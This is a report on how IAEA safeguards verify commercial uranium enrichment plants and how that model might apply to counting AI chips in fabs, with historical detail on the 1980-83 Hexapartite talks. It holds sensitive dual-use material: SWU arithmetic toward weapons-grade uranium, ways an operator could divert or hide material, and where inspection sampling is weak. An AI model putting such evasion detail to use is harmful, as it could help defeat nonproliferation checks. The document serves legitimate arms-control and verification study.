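# IAEA Safeguards at Commercial Uranium Enrichment Plants as a Model for Inspecting Chip Fabs

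## How centrifuge plants and chip fabs work, and what their owners keep secret

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, inspects plants that enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. An owner could use the same equipment to make uranium for bombs, so other governments want the plants inspected. But the plants use gas centrifuges, whose designs are secret because they are commercially valuable and could help another state towards a weapon. Inspectors therefore have to confirm what a plant makes without learning how its centrifuges are built. The IAEA has done this at commercial centrifuge plants since 1983, on terms that six governments negotiated. Safeguards are the measures it uses to verify that states use nuclear material and plants as they have declared.

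An inspector at a chip factory, or fab, would be in much the same position. No inspectorate counts AI chips in fabs today, but some published proposals would put inspectors there. Training and running the most capable AI models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors in a single installation. A handful of companies design these chips, Nvidia foremost among them, and most of them send their designs to one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Anyone with access can quickly copy a model's software, and data centres are numerous and scattered, but there are few leading-edge fabs, and each costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. If states ever agreed to limit AI chips, they would need to know how many were being made, and fabs are among the points where the supply is most concentrated and so easiest to count.

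### Uranium through a centrifuge plant

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel at 3 to 5 per cent. Enriched uranium is classed as low-enriched (LEU) below 20 per cent and highly enriched (HEU) at 20 per cent or above. Bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent.

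Uranium reaches the plant as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas with moderate heating. This incoming material, called the feed, travels in steel cylinders, and the common large type holds about 12 tonnes. Operators connect a cylinder to a feed station, warm it and let the gas flow at low pressure into the cascade hall, the building that houses the centrifuges.

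A centrifuge contains a tall, thin cylinder, called the rotor, that spins on a vertical axis inside a casing under vacuum. Rotors typically turn at more than 50,000 revolutions a minute. The spin drives the heavier gas molecules, which carry uranium-238, towards the wall, so the gas nearer the axis becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. A slower circulation of gas up and down the rotor multiplies the effect, and fixed scoops draw off a lighter stream at one end and a heavier stream at the other.

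A single centrifuge still achieves very little separation, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. The lighter stream from each stage goes forward to the next, and the heavier stream goes back to the one before. Adding stages in series raises the enrichment, while adding machines in parallel raises the quantity. A commercial hall usually contains many cascades side by side. Larger header pipes gather their output and carry it to withdrawal stations, where cooling turns the gas back into a solid inside fresh cylinders. The enriched output is called the product, and the depleted remainder, which is much larger, is called the tails.

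*International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 IAEA guide for plant designers and operators, includes a drawing of a typical layout. The feed, product and tails stations are in the same building as the centrifuge halls. Operators store product in a second building, where they also blend different enrichments to fill customers' orders. They may store tails for years, run them through the cascades again to extract more uranium-235, or send them to another plant for conversion into a more stable oxide. The guide advises designers to limit the number of openings through which material enters or leaves the process, because somebody could use any of them to add or remove uranium without declaring it.

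A plant's capacity is harder to express than a steelworks', because a tonne of product at 5 per cent takes much more effort than a tonne at 2 per cent. The industry's measure is the separative work unit (SWU), which expresses the amount of unmixing a plant performs. Three things determine it: how much product comes out, how enriched that product is, and how thoroughly the plant strips uranium-235 from the tails. The unit has the dimension of a mass, so engineers quote it in kilograms or tonnes, although nothing in the plant weighs that amount. For product P, tails W and feed F, with x standing for the uranium-235 fraction in each stream, the formula is

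SWU = P·V(x of product) + W·V(x of tails) − F·V(x of feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

A plant needs about 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium and 6.9 SWU to make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent uranium-235, if it leaves 0.25 per cent in the tails. If the operator lowers the tails to 0.15 per cent, the same kilogram takes 7.8 kilograms of natural uranium and 8.8 SWU. The operator can therefore save uranium by using more separative work, or the reverse, so a plant's SWU rating alone does not determine how much product it will make.

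Governments worry about plants that make only reactor fuel because enriching uranium to fuel level takes more than three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. By the same arithmetic, producing one kilogram at 90 per cent takes roughly 208 SWU from natural uranium, but about 46 from uranium at 4.5 per cent if the plant stops once the leftovers have fallen to the natural level.

Centrifuge plants run day and night for years. Gas is always entering and leaving every rotor, and each stage depends on a steady supply from its neighbours. Each time a machine starts, its rotor must also pass quickly through frequencies at which it resonates and may break. Some early models ran for more than thirty years without a stop, and cascades tolerate the loss of at least one machine. Once output is stable, halting a plant for a stocktaking is uneconomic, according to the IAEA's guide, so inspectors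 have to work while it runs. It helps that far more uranium passes through the plant in a year than is inside the machines at any moment, and that most of what inspectors need to measure is in cylinders.

Four companies do nearly all commercial uranium enrichment. By public estimates from the first half of the 2020s, Russia's Rosatom had capacity of about 27 million SWU a year. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, had about 18 million across plants in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Orano had 7.5 million at Tricastin in France, and the China National Nuclear Corporation had roughly 10 million, though the Chinese figure is the least certain. Urenco and Orano have both been expanding as Western utilities turn away from Russian supply, so present totals are probably somewhat higher. Much smaller plants operate in Japan, Brazil and Ohio. A large reactor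 uses about 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, which takes about 140,000 SWU to produce at 4.5 per cent enrichment.

A company can run a centrifuge plant without owning the design of its centrifuges. Orano, for example, gets its centrifuges from a joint venture with Urenco. A technology holder is any state or company that owns centrifuge designs.

### The legal footing

Inspectors enter plants under a safeguards agreement, a treaty between a state and the IAEA. What they may look for depends heavily on the type of agreement. Under the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the standard text for these comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, in 1971. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International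 Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it and related documents.

INFCIRC/153 requires a state to keep accounts of its nuclear material, report changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and describe each plant's purpose, nominal capacity, general layout and flow of material. Inspectors may examine the records, make their own measurements and set up their own instruments. In return, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state regards some drawings as particularly sensitive, inspectors read them on the state's premises and leave them there. During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points". The state may reject individual inspectors and send escorts with those it accepts. Inspectors may not operate the plant's equipment or tell its staff to do so.

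The text also limits inspection effort. For a plant working at or below 5 per cent enrichment, the annual maximum is a third of a "man-year" (100 days of one inspector's time) plus 0.4 days for every effective kilogram of inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant with a capacity of roughly 7 million SWU can make 1,000 tonnes of 4.5 per cent product a year. Counting its tails as well, its maximum would be about 1,070 inspector-days, or three people on site every day of the year. Actual inspection effort is well below that. The IAEA's guide describes one full verification of the inventory each year, with shorter visits about once a month or at random dates in between.

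Details about particular doors and pipes belong in what INFCIRC/153 calls subsidiary arrangements, and above all in the facility attachment, a confidential document that fixes the inspection procedures for one plant. The state and the IAEA can revise subsidiary arrangements by agreement without amending the treaty, which is useful because the industry keeps adding halls. Revisions of this kind changed when states must submit design information. Until 1992, a state could submit it as late as 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Under the standard rule, it is now due as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorise its construction.

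The Additional Protocol, whose model text is INFCIRC/540 of 1997, gives the IAEA more information and wider access. A state that accepts it describes every building on a nuclear site and reports certain manufacturing elsewhere, including the making of centrifuge rotor tubes. Inspectors may ask to see any place on the site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another reason. The state may ask for "managed access" to protect proprietary information, provided that the IAEA can still satisfy itself that there is no undeclared activity. At the end of 2025, the NPT Briefing Book listed 144 states with a protocol in force, in addition to Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Twelve more states, including Iran, had signed a protocol but not brought it into force.

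The NPT does not oblige the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards. They have accepted them through voluntary-offer agreements, partly to answer the complaint that inspection would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Each state lists eligible civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which ones to safeguard.

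The aims of inspection also differ between the two kinds of agreement, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Under a voluntary offer, they look only for withdrawal of material from the facilities they have selected. Of the four large enrichers, only Urenco has plants in states without nuclear weapons, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, so most of the world's commercial capacity is in countries where comprehensive agreements do not apply. Proposals to model chip inspections on enrichment safeguards should therefore specify which kind of agreement they mean.

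### A wafer through a foundry

A foundry is a company that makes chips in its fabs from other firms' designs. The customer's engineers start with a confidential design kit from the foundry, which describes what its process can and cannot build. Their work often takes a year or more and produces a file that specifies the shape of every layer of the chip. Specialists then write those shapes onto photomasks, flat plates that work much like photographic negatives. A leading-edge chip may need about eighty masks.

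A chip fab starts with wafers, polished silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Wafers move in lots of up to 25, each in a sealed pod that overhead carriers take from machine to machine. In each cycle, one tool deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a mask to print the pattern, and an etching tool removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Between these steps, other tools clean, polish and heat the wafer, implant atoms in it, and measure it repeatedly. The fab builds the transistors first and then stacks the wiring above them. For the finest layers it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

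A finished wafer has gone through many hundreds of steps, over a thousand in some processes, and has returned to the same types of machine dozens of times. A common industry rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per mask layer, so a wafer with eighty layers takes about 80 to 120 days.

Unlike a centrifuge plant, a fab is full of unfinished goods. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 90,000 in progress at any time, belonging to many customers and at every stage of completion. Software tracks each lot and controls where the carriers take it next.

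After the last layer, the fab tests the chips while they are still on the wafer. The share that works is called the yield. A saw or laser then separates the chips, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones. Packaging is elaborate for AI processors because the processor shares a package with stacks of fast memory from other manufacturers. Packaging and final testing add several weeks and often happen at a different site, sometimes run by a different company in a different country.

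The largest AI processors are close to the maximum area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 860 square millimetres. Around sixty chips of that size fit on a wafer, so a full lot of 25 wafers can carry some 1,500 of them before losses, in a pod that weighs less than ten kilograms. Uranium hexafluoride, by contrast, leaves an enrichment plant in cylinders too heavy to lift without a crane.

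Three companies run leading-edge fabs in 2026: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. By the end of 2025, all three had begun production with processes marketed as roughly "2 nanometre", a label for a generation that does not measure anything on the chip. TSMC keeps its newest processes in Taiwan and runs somewhat older ones in Arizona, Samsung's main advanced fabs are in South Korea, and Intel makes its latest generation in Arizona. Rapidus, a newer Japanese company, has a pilot line. China's largest foundry, SMIC, is some generations behind because export controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of the country, but it also makes AI processors, which an agreement covering only the newest processes would miss.

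Taiwan's place on this list raises a legal difficulty, since many governments do not recognise it as a state. Nuclear safeguards offer a rough precedent. According to the NPT Briefing Book, the IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan, including Additional Protocol measures, and its Board has decided to treat relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

### What the owners protect

Any encyclopedia describes the principle of the centrifuge and some details of old machines. Early British rotors were about two metres long, with an alloy body wrapped in glass fibre and epoxy. Current ones are more than four metres long. Technology holders keep secret the knowledge needed to make a rotor that lasts for decades at high speed: its exact dimensions, the materials and how to work them, the bearings, the balancing and the operating speed.

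Operators also keep secret how many centrifuges are in each stage of a cascade and how the pipes connect them. Because operators publish the capacity of their plants, anyone who knew the number of centrifuges could divide to get the output of a single machine, which is among the things competitors most want to know.

Centrifuge plant owners keep secrets for security as well as commercial reasons. Smugglers had carried centrifuge technology to at least three countries by the end of the twentieth century, and governments that hold it treat the important details as state secrets. IAEA inspectors are international civil servants of many nationalities, so even if the agency is honest, holders of the technology have to consider what knowledge each inspector might take home.

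A foundry's equivalent of the centrifuge rotor is its process recipe, which sets the order of the hundreds of steps and the gases, temperatures, pressures, timings and tool settings for each one. Rivals can buy most of the same machines from the same suppliers, so a good part of a foundry's lead comes from knowing how to run them. Foundries also keep their yields confidential. A customer who knew the true yield could work out what a working chip costs to make and bargain for a lower price, and a rival could tell how far along a new process was.

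A fab's secrets also have more owners than an enrichment plant's. The foundry owns the recipes and yields, the equipment makers own the workings of their lithography and etching machines, and the customer owns the design on the wafer. The size of the order is in effect the customer's secret as well, because competitors and investors could infer from it how many chips the customer expects to sell. Enrichment customers have commercial terms to protect, but the uranium an electricity company orders, enriched to 4.5 per cent for example, contains no secret design.

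This last difference may be the most awkward for an inspector, though no fab is under such inspection, so the point rests on reasoning alone. At an enrichment plant, a sample from a product cylinder reveals the enrichment of the uranium and almost nothing about the rotors that produced it, so the inspector can learn what he needs without learning the owner's secrets. At a foundry, the inspector would want to know whether a given lot carries an AI processor that the agreement covers, and the most direct evidence is the pattern on the masks, which is the customer's design. The foundry could not hand that over unless the customer, such as Nvidia, consented or its government compelled it to.

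## Three ways to misuse a declared plant

What inspectors need to see depends on the kind of cheating they are looking for. The IAEA plans for three possibilities at a declared enrichment plant. The operator might remove some of the declared uranium, bring in unrecorded uranium to make extra LEU, or enrich uranium beyond the plant's declared maximum. In the third case, the chief worry is HEU. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan et al., 2012) uses much the same list in its guidance for plant designers.

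"The operator" here can include the government. The IAEA makes safeguards agreements with governments, and its planners have to allow for a government taking part in the deception, so the national authority's reports may be as false as the plant's own records.

### Removing declared uranium

To divert declared uranium, someone has to take a cylinder, or part of its contents, out of the plant and then make the records agree with what is left. The IAEA sorts these falsifications by size. In a "gross defect", all or most of the material is missing, as when an empty cylinder is substituted for a full one. In a "partial defect", some fraction is missing. A "bias defect" is a very small shortfall, which an operator could produce by repeatedly skimming a little from a flow.

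Inspectors can identify an empty cylinder with a portable radiation detector and one missing a tenth of its contents with a good scale, but they may be able to detect skimming only through laboratory analysis. They therefore make many quick measurements and fewer slow, accurate ones.

An operator can also try to disguise the loss, for example by misreporting weights, using badly calibrated instruments, overstating waste or blaming a process upset. Each of these leaves a discrepancy between the records and a physical measurement, either for a single cylinder or in the plant's yearly material balance. Measurement error limits how small a discrepancy inspectors can detect.

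### Making extra LEU from undeclared feed

In this case, undeclared feed cylinders arrive, the plant processes their contents like any others, and the extra product and tails leave. No declared material goes missing, so the declared accounts can balance perfectly. The 1983 inspection approach did not deal with undeclared feed. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, still judged that the IAEA's methods needed strengthening before they could detect undeclared LEU production with adequate probability.

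A cheating state would have to enrich reactor-grade LEU further to make a bomb from it. But the declared plant has already done most of the separative work, so a much smaller hidden plant can do the rest.

The quantities are small for a commercial plant. Suppose the operator of a plant with a capacity of 7 million SWU a year wants an extra 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in 4.5 per cent product, which is about 1.7 tonnes of uranium. Making it takes roughly 15 tonnes of natural uranium, which fits in two large feed cylinders, and 11,500 SWU, which the plant performs in about fourteen hours.

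At some plants, the IAEA compares the separative work implied by the declared feed, product and tails with the plant's design capacity. An operator who always declares much less than the plant could make would have to explain the gap. But fourteen hours of misuse is less than 0.2 per cent of a year, and ordinary variation in output would probably hide it, so this comparison can detect only much larger cheating.

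Physical traces are more promising. Inspectors might find a cylinder with no entry in the records, a feed station in use when the records show it idle, or a pipe missing from the design drawings. The extra uranium must also have a source. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA checks the accounts of the country's other nuclear plants, and a loss may show up in one of those.

### Enriching above the declared maximum

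A centrifuge can enrich either natural uranium or uranium already at 5 per cent, so an operator could make HEU without a new kind of machine. The operator would still have to change the pipes and valves in the cascade hall or the equipment for feeding and withdrawing gas. Uranium enriched above the declared level would also be present.

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how inspectors look for both kinds of evidence on unannounced visits to the hall. They search for unreported equipment and altered pipework, measure enrichment through the walls of pipes, and wipe surfaces to collect particles of HEU. Between visits, continuous monitors on some product pipes measure enrichment.

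HEU probably leaves the most distinctive trace of the three cases, because there is no legitimate reason for it to be in a plant limited to 5 per cent enrichment. An undeclared cylinder of LEU looks exactly like a declared one, and inspectors can tell them apart only by the paperwork.

### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the IAEA works with the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the manufacture of one bomb. An SQ allows for losses during manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass. For HEU, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For LEU, natural uranium and depleted uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. One standard product cylinder at 4.5 per cent enrichment holds slightly less than that.

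According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in LEU, natural or depleted uranium at an enrichment plant within one year. It aims to detect the production and diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU within one month.

These time limits roughly match the IAEA's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is three to twelve months for LEU, which needs further enrichment, and one to three weeks for HEU in a compound such as uranium hexafluoride. The estimates assume that every necessary factory already exists and that the state has built and tested the rest of the weapon.

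Uranium enriched to 19 per cent is below the 20 per cent line and counts as LEU, so the one-year goal applies to it. But a plant that has made it from natural uranium has already done about nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

Quantity determines how many items inspectors must check on a visit. Take a store of 100 full feed cylinders, each containing about 60 kilograms of uranium-235. An operator who wants 75 kilograms and removes it by emptying cylinders must empty two. If inspectors check n cylinders at random out of N, and d of them are false, the chance of missing every false one is

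P(miss) = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. With two empty cylinders in the store, inspectors must check 30 to have at least an even chance of finding one. (An even chance is the standard that Durst and colleagues give for deliveries of feed.) If the SQ were half as large, emptying a single cylinder would be enough, and inspectors would have to check 50. An operator who instead took a tenth of the contents from each of thirteen cylinders would be easier to catch by sampling. Five checks would then give an even chance, but only with instruments accurate enough to notice that a tenth was missing.

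The timeliness goals determine how often inspectors must return. One thorough check a year can meet the goal for LEU but not for HEU. According to Durst and colleagues, the annual verification can take ten inspectors five working days, depending on the size of the plant. Where the visits between annual verifications are randomly timed, there are three to six a year. The IAEA also typically makes four to fourteen unannounced visits a year to the cascade hall. The hall visits average one a month only towards the upper end of that range. At the lower end, the IAEA has to rely more on its other measures and on the operator not knowing when the next visit will come.

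### Large plants and the one-month goal

The goal for HEU does not depend on the size of the plant. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, examined what that means for a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year (4,000 tSWU, or 4 million SWU), enough to fuel about thirty large reactors. Their model plant has eight units of 500 tSWU each. In their scenario, the operator reconfigures one unit to make weapons-grade uranium while the other seven keep making 5 per cent LEU to feed it.

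On those assumptions, the plant could produce 12 SQ a month as long as it had natural uranium. One SQ in this calculation is 26.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 94 per cent. If the plant had also stored ten days' output of LEU from the seven units, it could produce 17 SQ a month.

A simpler calculation had assumed that the whole plant switched to HEU and wasted no separative work. It gave about nine SQ a day until the stored LEU ran out. Allowing for the inefficiency of equipment designed for a different task roughly halved the production rate and cut the total yield from a given stock by a factor of six. The 17 SQ figure does not account for the time needed to reconfigure the unit and bring it to steady operation, which the three researchers think might take days. They chose round numbers for the machines and offer the results only as a qualitative guide.

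Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten before the plant's output fell below one SQ in the month that the IAEA allows for detection. Goldston and colleagues conclude that large plants present "a substantial challenge" to timely detection. They recommend instruments that would alert the IAEA quickly enough for it to send inspectors into the hall at two hours' notice, but they do not propose a shorter limit. They also point out that if instruments could clear product cylinders for shipment without waiting for an inspector, less LEU would be on site for an operator to misuse.

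Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated misuse during the changeover and in steady operation, and again found timely detection difficult. Goldston (2025), in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, called it "very difficult" to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful. Goldston is an author of all three papers, so they don't independently confirm one another. But the IAEA also accepts that some plants could turn LEU into HEU faster than planners once assumed.

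### The same three cases at a fab

Nobody has set detection goals for chips, so the counterparts here are reasoning by analogy.

A foundry could divert finished chips to an undeclared buyer, which is the equivalent of removing declared uranium from an enrichment plant. Foundries keep their yields secret, which would make this easier to hide. If 42 of the 60 large chips on a wafer work and the foundry reports 38, it can divert four from every wafer, or 100 from a full lot of 25 wafers. Inspectors could ask to see the scrapped chips. They could also compare the foundry's figures with the number of chips the packaging plant receives and the amount of memory the plant buys for them.

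Running extra wafers through a fab is equivalent to feeding undeclared uranium into an enrichment plant. The evidence would be in machine logs, carrier movements, and the consumption of gases and chemicals. Uranium is normally under safeguards before it reaches an enrichment plant, but no comparable system tracks blank wafers, which are ordinary industrial goods. However, an advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, so inspectors who arrived on a random day would have a fair chance of finding an undeclared lot still in process, provided they could recognise it.

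The nearest match to producing HEU is a foundry making a prohibited chip under a permitted product's name. The analogy is weakest here. A detector can tell HEU from LEU by their physical composition, but a prohibited chip is made of the same materials and with the same tools as a permitted one, and differs in its pattern, which the customer keeps secret.

Even the pattern on a wafer may not show whether its chips are allowed. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips in 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China. They used the same silicon as its A100 and H100 but had slower connections between chips. If an agreement limited connection speed in the same way, an inspector could not tell from a wafer which product its chips would become. The agreement would need a limit based on something fixed in the wafer, such as the number and type of arithmetic units, or inspectors would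 have to follow the chips through packaging and final testing.

This case may matter less for chips than for uranium. No amount of 4.5 per cent uranium will make a bomb unless somebody enriches it further, but an AI developer can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. A limit on total computing capacity would therefore probably be more useful than a list of banned products. Under such a limit, inspectors would have more reason to worry about diverted chips and extra wafers than about false names.

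### A significant quantity of chips

No agreed equivalent of the SQ exists for chips. One way to derive it is to start from the amount of computation that governments consider significant, and ask how many chips could perform it in a given time:

N = C / (p × u × t),

where N is the number of processors, C is the threshold in arithmetic operations, p is one processor's peak speed in operations a second, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and t is the time in seconds.

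Let C be 10²⁶ operations, the figure California's legislators chose in 2025 to define a frontier model. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation AI processor, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a 16-bit format that developers use for training. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of this speed and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each processor performs about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The job therefore needs roughly 14,300 processors.

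A B200 contains two large chips, so the total is 28,600 chips. With 60 chips on a wafer and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, each wafer supplies 42 good chips, so the significant quantity would be about 680 wafers, or 27 full lots. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month starts that many in about sixteen hours.

The figure of 680 wafers depends heavily on choices that are as much political as technical. It falls to 68 wafers, or about three lots, if the limit is set at 10²⁵ operations, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. At the original threshold, a developer that can wait a year instead of 90 days needs only about 170 wafers, because training does not use up chips. Waiting does not reduce the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The wafer figure would also need regular revision, because processors get faster and developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation.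 The existing stock matters too, since an extra 14,300 processors would mean little to a state that already had a million outside the agreement.

The time limit could be longer than the one for HEU. After the weeks of packaging and testing, somebody has to install the chips in a data centre, and in this example training takes another 90 days. A goal of detecting the loss within three months would leave inspectors some time before the model was finished. It would be too slow if the concern was running existing models, since a developer could do that as soon as the chips were installed.

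## How six governments agreed to let inspectors in, 1980 to 1983

Inspectors now routinely make unannounced visits to the cascade hall to look for HEU. In the 1970s, governments with centrifuge technology could not agree to let inspectors into the hall. They settled the question in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP), technical talks that ran from November 1980 to February 1983.

### The dispute of the 1970s

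The problem became practical in 1977, when comprehensive safeguards came into force in the Euratom countries. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a transcript from a training series by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They were allowed to work outside, but he says that from there they could not assure anyone that uranium wasn't being diverted or enriched further than declared. He is speaking from memory and dates his own part in the negotiations to 1985, after the HSP had ended, so his account is better evidence of what the argument was about than of when each step happened.

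The standard safeguards text, INFCIRC/153, gave some support to the case for keeping inspectors outside the cascade hall. It confines routine inspections to strategic points and lets a state ask for a separate accounting area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors could then measure only the uranium that entered and left the hall, and if the totals agreed, no declared uranium was missing.

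But an operator who brought in unrecorded uranium could make HEU inside the box without changing the declared totals. Whether that mattered depended on what safeguards were for. The United States thought safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should deal with undeclared material and activities, and West Germany and Japan disagreed. Both sides could find support in INFCIRC/153, which covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities but whose procedures mostly concern the material the state reports.

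Governments also argued about how much inspection a plant should have to accept, according to the Belfer Center seminar summary *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*. The speaker, Mark Walker, later worked with Goldston on the simulations of plant misuse. He had searched government archives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that these political disagreements dominated discussion of centrifuge safeguards throughout the 1970s and into the early 1980s.

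Some governments also distrusted American motives. In 1977, the United States had launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large joint study of how countries could use nuclear power without spreading the means to make bombs. Other participants suspected that it was really meant to stop states without nuclear weapons from building plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. The United States was also the main Western seller of enrichment. A proposal from Washington to send inspectors into European and Japanese centrifuge halls could easily look like part of the same effort or a way to burden competitors.

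The IAEA had no established practice that could settle the matter. In 1980 it acknowledged in its *Bulletin* that it had no experience of safeguarding enrichment plants. It had the broad outlines of an approach but no definitive procedures. The same year, Menzel, Boright and Brenner brought together the positions the United States had taken over several years in *Views on International Safeguards at Uranium Enrichment Plant*. They concentrated on the first steps towards effective IAEA safeguards, and accepted that these had to avoid compromising sensitive information.

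### Six governments and two inspectorates

The name "hexapartite" can confuse readers because eight delegations took part in the project. Menzel (1984) counts six technology holders plus the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, a report based on the participants' text. The official in PNNL's transcript names the six as the three Urenco countries (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), Japan, Australia and the United States. Menzel's wording shows that "hexapartite" refers to these governments, although treating the Urenco countries as one party and including the two inspectorates also gives six.

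Inspections would affect the six governments to different degrees. Britain and the Netherlands already had centrifuge plants, at Capenhurst and Almelo, and West Germany was preparing to build one at Gronau. Japan was operating a pilot plant, and the United States was building a very large plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. Australia had a research programme but no commercial plant.

Britain and the United States were the only participants with nuclear weapons. France also had them, but it enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older process that pushes the gas through porous barriers, so it had no centrifuge plant to discuss. The Soviet Union had operated centrifuges since the 1960s without publicly disclosing it, and took no part.

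Euratom took part because it runs an inspectorate for its member states, separate from the IAEA's. An agreement on access to Almelo or Capenhurst therefore had to work for both sets of inspectors.

### Sifting the options for Portsmouth

The participants divided the technical work among teams. Team 3 dealt with checking a plant's uranium accounts, and Team 4 dealt with access to the cascade hall. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 13 April 1981), an American contribution to Team 4, used the planned Portsmouth plant as its example. Gordon, Stewart and their colleagues worked at three US national laboratories and at Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge enrichment plant for the US government.

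The design for Portsmouth called for eight process buildings, although the government had authorised only the first two. Each would hold 48 cascades in eight groups called trains. Overhead cranes would lift centrifuges in and out, and utility bays at both ends would contain pumps, electrical equipment and chemical traps for uranium hexafluoride. The feed and withdrawal stations would be elsewhere on the site.

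Gordon and colleagues first asked which kinds of misuse an inspector inside a process building could detect. Cascades making extra LEU would be operating normally, so access to the hall was mainly useful for finding HEU, which the team considered the most important task anyway.

They then listed every combination of instrument, location, purpose and working arrangement. There were five types of fixed radiation monitor and seven portable types. The five locations were the cascade floor, the utility bays, the crane bays, the roof and special openings in the end walls. The purpose could be either to confirm that there was no HEU or to check the amount of uranium present.

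The working arrangements determined how much the IAEA had to trust the plant's staff. For fixed monitors, inspectors could install and maintain the equipment, install it and leave maintenance to the staff, or leave both jobs to the staff and check the results remotely. For portable monitors, either an inspector or a member of staff could take the readings. The total was

(5 × 3 × 5 × 2) + (7 × 2 × 5 × 2) = 150 + 140 = 290 combinations.

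The team discarded 171 as irrelevant, such as a monitor for cascade pipes on the roof, where there are no such pipes. It rejected another 26 as impracticable and 9 as ineffective, which left 84. The team grouped these by location and working arrangement into 14 strategies. It then merged six pairs of similar strategies and added two that combined fixed and portable instruments, for a final list of ten.

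| Strategy | Location | Who handles the instruments | Estimated entry to the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cascade floor and utility bays | Inspectors install fixed monitors | Quarterly to yearly |
| 2 | Crane bays | Inspectors install fixed monitors | Quarterly to yearly |
| 3 | Roof | Inspectors use fixed or portable monitors | Little or none |
| 4 | Openings in the end walls | Inspectors use fixed or portable monitors | Little or none |
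| 5 | Cascade floor and utility bays | Staff, with devices that verify location | Little or none |
| 6 | Crane bays | Staff, with cameras watching from the end walls | Little or none |
| 7 | Cascade floor and utility bays | Inspectors carry portable monitors | Weekly to monthly |
| 8 | Overhead crane | Inspectors carry portable monitors | Weekly to monthly |
| 9 | Crane bays | Inspectors use fixed and portable monitors | Quarterly |
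| 10 | Cascade floor and utility bays | Inspectors use fixed and portable monitors | Quarterly |

Gordon and colleagues concluded that frequent access to the cascade floor would give inspectors most of the information relevant to safeguards, but could also expose the most technology. Of the ten strategies, frequent short-notice visits with portable instruments (strategy 7) offered the best chance of detecting misuse but carried the greatest risk of disclosing secrets.

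Several of the alternatives were meant to keep inspectors at a distance from the centrifuges. In strategy 8, an escort would lead the inspector up to an overhead crane, perhaps by a covered stairway, and special equipment would lower a detector onto the centrifuges the inspector chose. Instruments on the roof would be even less intrusive, but some portable types would not work there because too little radiation would reach them. Even the strategies with little or no routine entry might require inspectors to go inside at other times to confirm that the assumptions behind the measurements still held.

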